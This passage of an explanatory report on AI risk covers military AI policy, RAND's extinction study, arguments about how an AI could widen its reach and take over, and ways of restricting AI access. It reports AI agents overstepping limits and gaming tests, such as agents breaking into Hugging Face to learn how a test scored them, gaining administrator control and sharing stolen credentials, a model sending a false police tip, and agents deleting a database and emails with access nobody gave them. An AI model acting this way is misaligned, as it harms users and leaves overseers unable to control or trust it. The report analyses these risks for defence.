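Payne's games are weak evidence of how likely an AI is to start a nuclear war, because no country lets a language model decide whether to launch. A model's choice in the games took effect at once, whereas a real leader would hear from generals, diplomats and allies, and other people would have to carry out the order. The models also had no population to lose, and they may have treated the crisis as a game to win, as people often do with board games about war.

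They are more informative about the quality of advice. A leader can reject a recommendation to attack, but may never think of a concession that the adviser left off the list. Payne cites a study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario. A leader's staff could partly correct for this by asking several models, but models tend to share errors, and none of Payne's three ever proposed giving way.

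The human check is weakest after a warning of a nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and the leader may have only a few of those minutes to decide how to respond. In 1983, a Soviet computer reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. An AI that confidently confirmed the warning might have made it much harder for him to trust his own judgment.

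In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint political statement included no inspections or penalties. It covered only the decision itself, so a military could abide by it and still use AI to detect a launch, estimate the damage and rank the responses. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had committed more broadly to keeping humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision.

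### The American rules on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the 2012 version required senior officials to review a proposed autonomous weapon unless it fell under an exemption, such as the one for cyber weapons. Contrary to common belief, the policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

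Under the current directive, weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The US government has called this wording deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. A ship's missile defence may reasonably need less human judgment than a drone over a city. But an official who wants to approve a weapon can also interpret "appropriate" loosely. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on waivers of the review and noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations.

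In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was due in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to undo than the directive, which the Pentagon can revise on its own.

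The Pentagon also plans to buy far more autonomous weapons. It asked Congress to increase the budget of its autonomous warfare group about 240-fold in one year, from $225 million to $55 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027. The number of weapons may therefore grow before anyone outside the Pentagon knows which rules will apply to them.

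### The United Nations talks

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so armed forces using them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Countries have not agreed on a treaty specifying which autonomous weapons these laws rule out.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover landmines and blinding lasers, among other weapons, have discussed an instrument on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of the instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its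 legal form.

The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. The Committee wants a ban on weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. In October, 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a few members can block what most want. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate to this rule.

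### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies an AI can also try to limit how the military uses it. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action.

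In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. The government had never publicly applied it to an American firm. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that in March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". At the time, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

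The courts have since reached different results under two laws. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Lin ruled against the Pentagon again in August, calling its decision "illegal and baseless". In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other parts of the government can still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

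The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude to prevent uses the military considered authorised. The government had also argued that the restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, which is a real danger for any army that depends on a supplier's software. But the supplier's power to refuse also makes its limits an independent check, because limits that the customer could switch off would depend on the customer's own restraint.

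One company's refusal limits the military's use of only that company's model. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum describes plans to bring in advanced models from several suppliers quickly. If Anthropic's concern about reliability is correct, replacing Claude with another company's model might not solve the problem.

### Comparing a weapon with a building controller

The same mistake matters more in a weapon than in a heating system. The table shows why by comparing the factors that determine severity for an armed drone that selects its own targets and for an AI that controls a building's heating.

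| Factor | Armed drone | Building controller |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per action | Can kill several people | Usually discomfort or wasted energy |
| Reversibility | None for deaths | Nearly complete, except for things like spoiled medicines |
| Time to intervene | Seconds, or none without a radio link | Usually minutes to hours |
| Independent limits | Fuel, range, size of the warhead | Cut-outs, relief valves, manual switches |
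| Number of units | Thousands in a large force | Possibly millions with the same software |
| Coupling | Enemy retaliation, other drones | The power grid |

The drone is worse than the building controller on each of the first four factors, which describe a single action. Its first mistake may kill a family, whereas the controller can make a hundred mistakes without anyone noticing. The drone's independent limits restrict only its range and the size of the explosion it can cause, so they do little to protect the people it attacks.

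Many controllers could still do more harm than one drone. The Texas blackouts of February 2021, which did not involve AI, give a rough idea of how many it would take. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power during a severe cold spell, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, or about one for every 18,000 customers who lost power. At that rate, cutting power to 55,000 customers would kill about as many people as a drone strike that killed three. The number of customers needed is probably higher, because some of the 246 deaths were unrelated to the blackouts.

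Controllers could do that much damage only if a shared fault or a single command affected them all at once, residents could not switch their heating back on by hand, and the grid's own protections failed to contain the problem. It would also have to happen in dangerous weather or on a grid already close to its limits, because the same fault in 55,000 buildings on a mild day might kill nobody.

Weapons also come in large numbers. A shared fault that made 1,000 drones each kill three people by mistake would cause 3,000 deaths. At the Texas rate, a blackout would have to affect about 55 million customers to kill as many people. To match a nuclear weapon that killed 100,000 people, it would have to affect about 1.8 billion customers, more than any power grid in the world supplies.

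## Whether an AI could combine channels to cause a global catastrophe

Harm through a single channel usually has a limit. A drone runs out of fuel, and a cascading power failure normally stops at the edge of the connected grid. An AI that used people, software and machines together might get past such limits. For example, it could persuade an engineer to connect a device, take over a plant through that device, and use the plant to threaten a city. The most extreme version of this worry is that an AI could kill everyone.

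### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research institute RAND, examines that possibility. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, since survivors might rebuild.

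They considered three routes. The table draws on Vermeer's article and on The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length.

| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | The researchers could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
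| Deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | The AI would have to hide manufacturing on a huge scale |

Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The last survivors would also be the hardest to find, and an AI would have to keep looking for them after killing the people who ran the power stations and repaired its computers.

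The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to keep others from noticing
- the ability to keep running without human upkeep

Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But he says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a long series of difficult steps.

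The study mostly treats the routes one at a time, which may understate the danger. It acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods. For example, a disease would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered.

### A chain and a list of alternatives

An AI that needs all four things fails if it lacks any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a future AI has a 10% chance of acquiring each. If the chances are independent, its chance of acquiring all four is 1 in 10,000. If instead any one of four routes were enough, and each had a 10% chance of working, also independent of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be about 34%.

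An AI would have to meet all of RAND's requirements, but there may be several ways to meet each one. It might gain control of a factory by breaking into its computers, by deceiving its manager, or by being put in charge by the owner. If each requirement can be met in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, the AI has a 27% chance of meeting any one requirement and about a 1 in 185 chance of meeting all four. That is more than 50 times the chance it would have with only one way to meet each requirement.

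The requirements may not be independent either. A system that can plan well enough to run factories without people can probably also plan how to deceive them. If there were a 2% chance of building a system with a general ability that met all four requirements, the chance of all four being met would be at least 2%, however unlikely each looked separately.

An attack that requires several steps still gives defenders an advantage, because they only have to block one step, and they can block some without knowing anything about AI. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic detection, all of which would also help against human attackers. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking a step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that the overall risk also depends on the alternative pathways. An adversary might also find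 a method other than the three RAND examined.

### Losing control first

Critics of the study say extinction is the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction much later, if at all. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they intend to rule. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed roughly 1,000 of the country's 9 million people.

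If an AI took control first, several of RAND's obstacles would matter less. It could acquire the four things one at a time, whereas a secret attack requires all of them at once. It would no longer have to hide, and it could order people to maintain its computers and build robots, even if that took decades.

The Dutch example shows that a takeover may require few deaths, but it may still require great power, since Germany already had an army in the country. An AI would need something that made resistance look equally hopeless, and the critics' case depends on whether an AI could get it.

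Critics are also not much reassured that a catastrophe might fall short of extinction. A war that killed nine people in ten would be consistent with RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer himself calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and the study warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain influence over their future. In simplified notation, their formula for the total probability is:

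P = C × (1 − Q) + G

C is the chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that people avoid all three permanent outcomes after such a catastrophe. G is the chance of reaching one of those outcomes without one. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but if C were 5%, Q 90% and G 1%, the total chance of a permanent outcome would be 1.5%, and two-thirds of it would come from paths with no catastrophe. Halving the 10% chance of not avoiding these outcomes after a catastrophe would reduce the total only to 1.25%.

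G covers a gradual loss of control. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that humanity could lose control quickly, through a "rogue AI" event, or gradually. On the gradual path, governments and companies hand over one decision after another, so the AI does not have to seize anything. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not disempower people as long as they can still replace the system or change its goals. Showing that the loss was permanent would require explaining why people could never do either again, which is much harder than showing that they had become dependent.

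### The argument that an AI can widen its own reach

To take over suddenly, an AI would have to obtain power that nobody had given it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has argued for more than two decades that a sufficiently capable system could do this starting with very little. Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes a scenario Yudkowsky published in 2022. In it, an AI with internet access orders materials from online laboratories and pays or persuades someone to combine them, without revealing that it is an AI. The materials form a microscopic factory that builds more machines.

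In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer fictional story in which an AI gets out of its developer's computers, obtains money and gets people to do physical work for it. They do not claim to know the real steps. They compare this to playing against a strong chess program, where a player can confidently predict defeat without predicting the moves.

Nintil's essay leaves out microscopic factories because many readers find them implausible. It also assumes that an AI can't suddenly make itself far more intelligent and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. It then describes a company the size of Google whose staff share thoughts instantly, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than normal. The essay concludes that an AI equivalent to such a company could threaten humanity, given enough time.

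Without the speculative technology, the argument has five premises:

1. More reach helps an AI achieve almost any goal, so it will try to get more.
2. One channel is enough to start with.
3. Through that channel, it can persuade or pay people to do what it cannot do itself.
4. Money and computers buy further reach.
5. Each gain makes the next one easier, and the gains come faster than people can respond.

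### Whether more reach is worth the cost

An AI trying to cure a disease could run more experiments if it had more laboratories. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical work showing that in some models of decision-making, the best strategy tends to keep options open or gain power. They caution that this does not mean trained systems will find or follow such strategies.

Gaining reach also takes time and resources. A chess player with an hour on the clock gains nothing by spending it raising money for a better computer. Most people could achieve their goals more easily if they ruled the world, but hardly anyone tries, because the attempt would take great effort and almost certainly fail.

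The premise is therefore more convincing for small steps than for large ones. An agent with a task to finish in an hour may have good reason to use a password it has found, but no reason to begin a ten-year plan to control a country. It would prefer the plan only if its goal extended far into the future or if it found taking over much easier than people do.

### Starting with text alone

An AI that can only answer questions has the narrowest scope of action to start from. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this an Oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because it could manipulate the people who read its answers. They considered precautions that included isolating the machine, restricting its answers and resetting it after each question so that it could not carry a plan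 over to the next.

In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI to test whether it could persuade a human guard to release it. He and the person playing the guard exchanged text messages for at least two hours, and the guard could win simply by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky reported that he won the first two games and one of the next three. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check what persuaded the guards. The guards were also volunteers in a game, and an employee who would lose a job by giving in might have held out.

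Companies have since made much of this debate obsolete by connecting their chatbots to email, files and payment systems. Customers find the chatbots more useful that way, so companies have a commercial reason to grant this access without the AI having to persuade them. Nintil noted that people could turn a question-answering AI into an agent without much difficulty.

A chatbot that could still act only through text might get access to computers and accounts from its users. Someone who had confided in it for months might install a program it recommended or give it a password. If one user in a million agreed to do this, a chatbot with 800 million users would have 800 helpers. Nobody has tested whether months of trust make people more willing to agree.

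Most of those helpers could offer only their own laptops and email accounts, though a few might work at a bank or a power company. The chatbot would also have to coordinate them across separate conversations. Without shared memory or another way to pass messages, the copy talking to a bank employee would have no information about what another copy had arranged with an engineer at the power company.

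### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society can keep even very capable AI systems from becoming powerful. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. It divides loss of control into two steps, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and that power then leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they would concentrate on preventing the first step. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about doing this, and so try to ensure that powerful systems have the right goals.

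"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that organisations will give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In its example, a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible tries to steal them, and its owner shuts it down long before anyone would let it run a factory.

A deceptive system could pass these early tests and misbehave once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as access to the model's internals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning its goals with human goals.

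Organisations' behaviour so far gives each side some support. Google let an AI run its cooling plants directly only after an earlier version had spent about two years making recommendations. At PocketOS, by contrast, an agent deleted the live database with a token that nobody had deliberately given it. Giving a system more important jobs gradually does not help much if it can find the credentials for those jobs while doing a minor one.

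Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though armed forces have strong reasons to adopt it quickly. They concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, but they see this mainly as a problem of concentrated power, which they would address by keeping AI decentralised.

### Recruiting people

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that in most tests of AI persuasion, participants have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. The 2026 experiment in which an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers doesn't settle whether their prediction is right, because participants were only giving away part of a £1 bonus.

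An AI could get around their prediction by paying people, because a courier who delivers a parcel for a fee is acting out of self-interest. The need for secrecy is the main limit on what an AI can buy this way. A harmless errand needs no explanation, but a project that could threaten a country would involve many people over a long time. If each of 100 helpers independently had a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the project, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. Dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces lowers each helper's chance of noticing but requires more helpers.

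Persuasion on a national scale also depends on what people already want. Nintil argues that Hitler's oratory worked partly because many Germans already felt humiliated after the First World War. No speaker could have persuaded the same crowds to devote their lives to making paperclips. An AI might therefore find it easier to use an existing grievance than to win support for an unfamiliar goal, although its followers might not do everything it wanted.

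### What money and computers can buy

An AI might get money as criminals already do, by hacking companies and demanding ransom. Nintil describes a meat company that paid hackers $11 million in 2021 and a pipeline operator that paid $5 million. But large-scale computing is expensive. OpenAI's search of its own records for rogue activity costs more than half a million dollars a day, so the larger ransom would pay for about three weeks of that search.

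An AI could avoid the cost by taking over other people's computers, but a large model does not fit on most of them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing them at two bytes each takes 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Nintil therefore expects that an AI could make useful copies of itself only in large data centres, which tend to be better protected.

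Reviewers of the essay disagreed, pointing out that intruders might use part of a data centre without the owner noticing, and that developers can compress models. One cited a simulation in which training a large model on processors spread across distant cities took only 1.3 to 3.5 times as long. A handful of companies could find and stop most copies if they need a data centre, but there would be far more places to hide them if compressed copies were just as capable.

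Machines and materials are a tighter limit. A program can design a factory in minutes, but people still have to build it. Nintil gives the example of an AI sent to the Amazon jungle or to seventeenth-century London, where it could do very little. It would be more dangerous today because businesses across much of the economy take orders over the internet.

Disconnecting equipment from the internet doesn't always keep attackers out. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant by changing their controls, which were offline. It could spread on USB drives that people plugged into the plant's computers. No AI was involved, but the attack combined all three channels: people, software and physical systems.

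Robots might eventually do the physical work for which an AI would otherwise need people. RAND warns that millions of robots could be only "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. In the scenario for another RAND exercise, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. To meet the fourth requirement in RAND's extinction study, such robots would have to repair power lines, replace broken processors and eventually make new processors, a task that takes thousands of specialised suppliers today.

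### Whether the gains compound

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose to an AI because its advantages build on each other. An AI that starts with $1,000 and increases its money by half every month would have about $130,000 after a year and $2.2 billion after three. If it lost a tenth every month instead, it would have about $280 after a year. Their argument depends on the AI's gains continuing to compound until it is too powerful to stop.

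Growth often slows with scale. A thief who steals $1,000 may go unnoticed, but one who steals $1 billion will have banks and police looking for the money. The easiest targets also run out first.

Society has a large head start as well. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and relied on the work of generations before them. An AI slightly more intelligent than the project's best scientist could not have replaced the whole project. A million copies might have come closer, but they would still have needed physical materials such as uranium. People opposing such an AI would also have AI tools, so it would have to outperform humans using systems nearly as good as itself.

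Uncertainty also limits long plans. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because these depend heavily on chance. Nintil distinguishes code from society, since an AI can try something on a copy of a program a million times but can't run trials of a civil war. Repeated trials might let it find attacks as surprising as the one used by the Pegasus spyware, which took over phones through a flaw in an old image format. The comparison with chess therefore fits computer security much better than politics, and an AI's gains are most likely to compound in the software channel.

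### What the 2026 incidents add

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid did. The break-ins of 2026 provide new evidence about some of the five premises.

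| Premise | What happened in 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tries to get more reach | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test would score them | Whether an agent would do so for a goal that lasted beyond its task |
| One channel is enough | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate reached the internet | Whether an AI could do the same with text alone |
| People can be recruited | An agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer, who refused | Whether people would accept serious risks for an AI |
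| Money and computers buy more reach | Agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Whether an AI could pay for its own computers or keep stolen ones |
| Gains outpace the response | Hundreds of agents shared the credentials they found | Whether such gains could continue once defenders were looking for them |

The first premise gained the most support, but only for small steps. Each agent was trying to pass a test, and none is known to have planned beyond it.

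Nintil had named the large data centres as the places to defend, and expected that even a highly capable AI would struggle to get full control of one. In the takeover inside OpenAI, agents controlled only part of the company's infrastructure, but some of them reused keys that earlier agents had left there, so on a small scale one gain did make the next easier.

The evidence for the fifth premise is weaker, because Hugging Face ended the agents' access within days. However, OpenAI took weeks to understand its own warnings, and a system trying to survive might have used that time to prepare.

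The incidents provide almost no evidence about the physical steps. No agent took over a factory or a weapon, or built a machine. Every agent ran on computers that people powered, cooled and repaired, so RAND's fourth requirement remains untested.

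## Preventing harm by restricting what an AI can reach

People can restrict an AI's scope of action at four points: when they decide whether to deploy it, when they connect it to tools and accounts, when they set what it may do with each connection, and when it needs something that an outside company supplies.

| Point | Who decides | Example of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The organisation that wants to use the AI | A hospital does not let an AI set drug doses |
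| Affordance | Whoever installs the AI | The AI gets no email account |
| Permission | The owner of the account | The AI may read email but not send it |
| Outside resource | The supplier | A bank refuses to open an account |

### Apollo's recommendations

Stix and colleagues advise organisations to first ask whether a deployment is high-stakes. They say three settings deserve particular care: critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research, where an AI that speeds up the development of its successors could have serious consequences. The organisation should then assume the AI will malfunction at some point, list the plausible ways it could fail, and trace how each failure might spread to connected systems. If the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, the organisation should not deploy the AI.

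Stix and colleagues would refuse to give an AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits, because a loss of control would have "critical and absolute consequences". A flat ban is also harder to erode than a rule with exceptions, since an official who can argue every year that the latest safeguards are good enough will probably succeed eventually. The ban might exclude an AI that was safer than the people it replaced, but nobody could establish that beforehand. Like the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, the ban would still let an AI interpret a missile warning for the leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

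For each affordance, Stix and colleagues ask whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. For example, an AI that can create cloud accounts may also be able to assign itself more computing power or raise its own privileges.

A web browser has similar side effects. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. A tool that could load pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip from being sent, even with the gap in the instructions.

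Stix and colleagues would give an AI only the permissions its task requires, and would weigh the convenience of each one against the oversight people lose. Permission to run any code is especially risky because the AI can then act without its user's knowledge. A more capable system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more access, so an organisation could reserve that decision for someone who doesn't work with the AI. They also advise repeating the whole review at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes, since one new tool can make an ordinary deployment high-stakes.

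### Least privilege in an office

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. Suppose an office agent's only job is to find times when five colleagues can meet, but whoever set it up logged it in to a manager's whole account because that was the quickest way to make it work.

| Access | What a mistake or an attacker could do | Enough to find a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | Read, send and delete email, share files, reset passwords for other services | Yes |
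| Read and change calendars | Cancel meetings, invite strangers | Yes |
| Read calendars | Reveal what the meetings are about | Yes |
| See only free and busy times | Reveal when people are busy | Yes |

The agent can do its job with any of these, so under least privilege it should see only free and busy times. Access to the whole account is much more dangerous than it looks, because many websites send password-reset links by email. Someone who controls the manager's inbox may be able to get into the payroll system too.

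To narrow the agent's access, the manager replaces the login with a token that can only be used to look up free and busy times. If the agent then tries to delete a file, the server rejects the request. The restriction holds even if the model loses its instructions, as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails did, or follows a hostile message hidden in a meeting invitation.

If the manager also wants the agent to book the meetings, it needs more access. Some calendar services may not let an agent add meetings without also letting it cancel them. In that case, the company could put a short program between the agent and the calendar. The program holds the token that permits both actions, which the agent never sees, and accepts only requests to create a meeting with colleagues. Someone has to write and maintain this program, which helps explain why people grant access to the whole account instead.

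The manager also has to consider permissions together. An agent that can read private emails but can't send anything out can reveal their contents only to its user. If it can also open web pages, an attacker might trick it into sending those contents out as part of a web address. And a narrow token provides little protection if the old login is still in a file on the same computer, where the agent could find it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

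### The steps to misuse

Least privilege helps an owner who wants to avoid harm, but a criminal will give an agent as much access as possible, so other people have to prevent the harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use the term "Misuse Chain" for the steps a misuse must go through before it causes harm, and classify countermeasures by the step they affect. Developers can limit who uses a model and for what purposes, filter its outputs or make them traceable to a user. Governments can restrict the resources needed to build a model. Anderljung and Hazell also argue that some things other than AI will need new restrictions.

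A fraudster who wants to send each victim a convincing, tailored email needs an AI model that will write the emails, information about the victims, an email service that will deliver the messages, and a bank account to receive the money. If the model's developer, the email company and the bank each independently stop half of the attempts that reach them, only one attempt in eight succeeds, so none of the three has to be very good at detecting fraud.

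If a model refuses, however, the fraudster can try again or switch to another model. The attacker in the PaperCut campaign used a model from DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, so a refusal by another company's model might have changed little. The later steps matter more where the first is easy to get around.

### Screening outside resources

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* is mainly about people who misuse AI, but an AI acting on its own would also need things it could not make. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences so that causing severe harm still takes considerable resources and skill, even with AI's help.

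*Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the journal version of the earlier paper, cites the screening of DNA orders as an example. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which manufactures it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Screening works whether or not an AI was involved in the order.

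Screening of DNA orders is incomplete because some suppliers don't do it and some laboratories have their own machines for making DNA. Software that relies on a list of known dangers may miss a new one. Harmless organisms share much of their DNA with dangerous relatives, so experts have to examine many false alarms. Customer checks provide little protection against someone with bad intentions who works at a respectable laboratory.

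Laws against money laundering require banks to verify the identity of people who open accounts. An AI has no passport, so it can't open an ordinary account in its own name. But the check doesn't establish who will give the account's instructions, so an agent can use its owner's payment card, and a criminal can pay someone to lend an account. Anyone can also create a cryptocurrency wallet without proving their identity, although exchanges that convert the currency into ordinary money usually require proof.

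Renting computers from a cloud company often requires little more than a working payment card. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Such a rule would make it harder to rent many processors under a false name, but it would not stop someone from using a foreign provider or taking over computers that a verified customer had already rented. OpenAI's agents did the latter on their way to Hugging Face by using a system that a Modal customer had left open.

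### The cost to legitimate users

Restrictions also block people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that limits on capabilities may reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, so it stops 900 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $1 of someone's time, the filter costs about $100,000 a day. It is worth having only if the misuses it prevents would have done more than about $111 of harm each, on average. If two-thirds of the blocked malicious users switch to another chatbot, the filter prevents only 300 misuses, and the threshold rises to about $333.

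By this measure, a filter that blocks junk advertising could easily do more harm than good, while a filter that blocks help with biological weapons would be justified if it prevented even one attack in decades. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses. A vaccine laboratory could then get answers that a chatbot refuses to give the public. Vetting blocks much less legitimate use than a general ban, but it favours people at established institutions over students and small companies. It also fails if someone steals a vetted user's account.

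### Laws that sort AI by its use

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The high-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers of such systems must manage the risks, keep records and design them so that people can oversee and stop them.

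These duties were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. Six days before the deadline, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. Until the new dates, utilities can connect AI to their equipment without meeting these duties, though other safety and security laws still apply.

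A law based on intended use can miss what a system can reach. Suppose a water company uses an agent to answer questions about bills, which is not a high-risk use under the Act's infrastructure category. If the billing computers share a network with the pumps, a capable agent might reach the pumps, and the company would have had no duty under the Act to prepare for that. The Act also exempts military uses, which fall under separate rules on weapons.

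Other rules apply to the most capable models whatever their use. Stix and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats loss of control as a risk that developers should assess and reduce. Under California's Senate Bill 53, loss of control is a critical incident that developers must identify and report. These rules would cover the model behind the billing agent, but its developer may not know that the water company has connected the model to a network that includes pumps.

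### Why access tends to widen

Stix and colleagues doubt that organisations will keep restricting AI's access even if they begin carefully. They expect AI to become more useful and organisations to respond by giving it more permissions and more sensitive work. They call the eventual result a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could obtain, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

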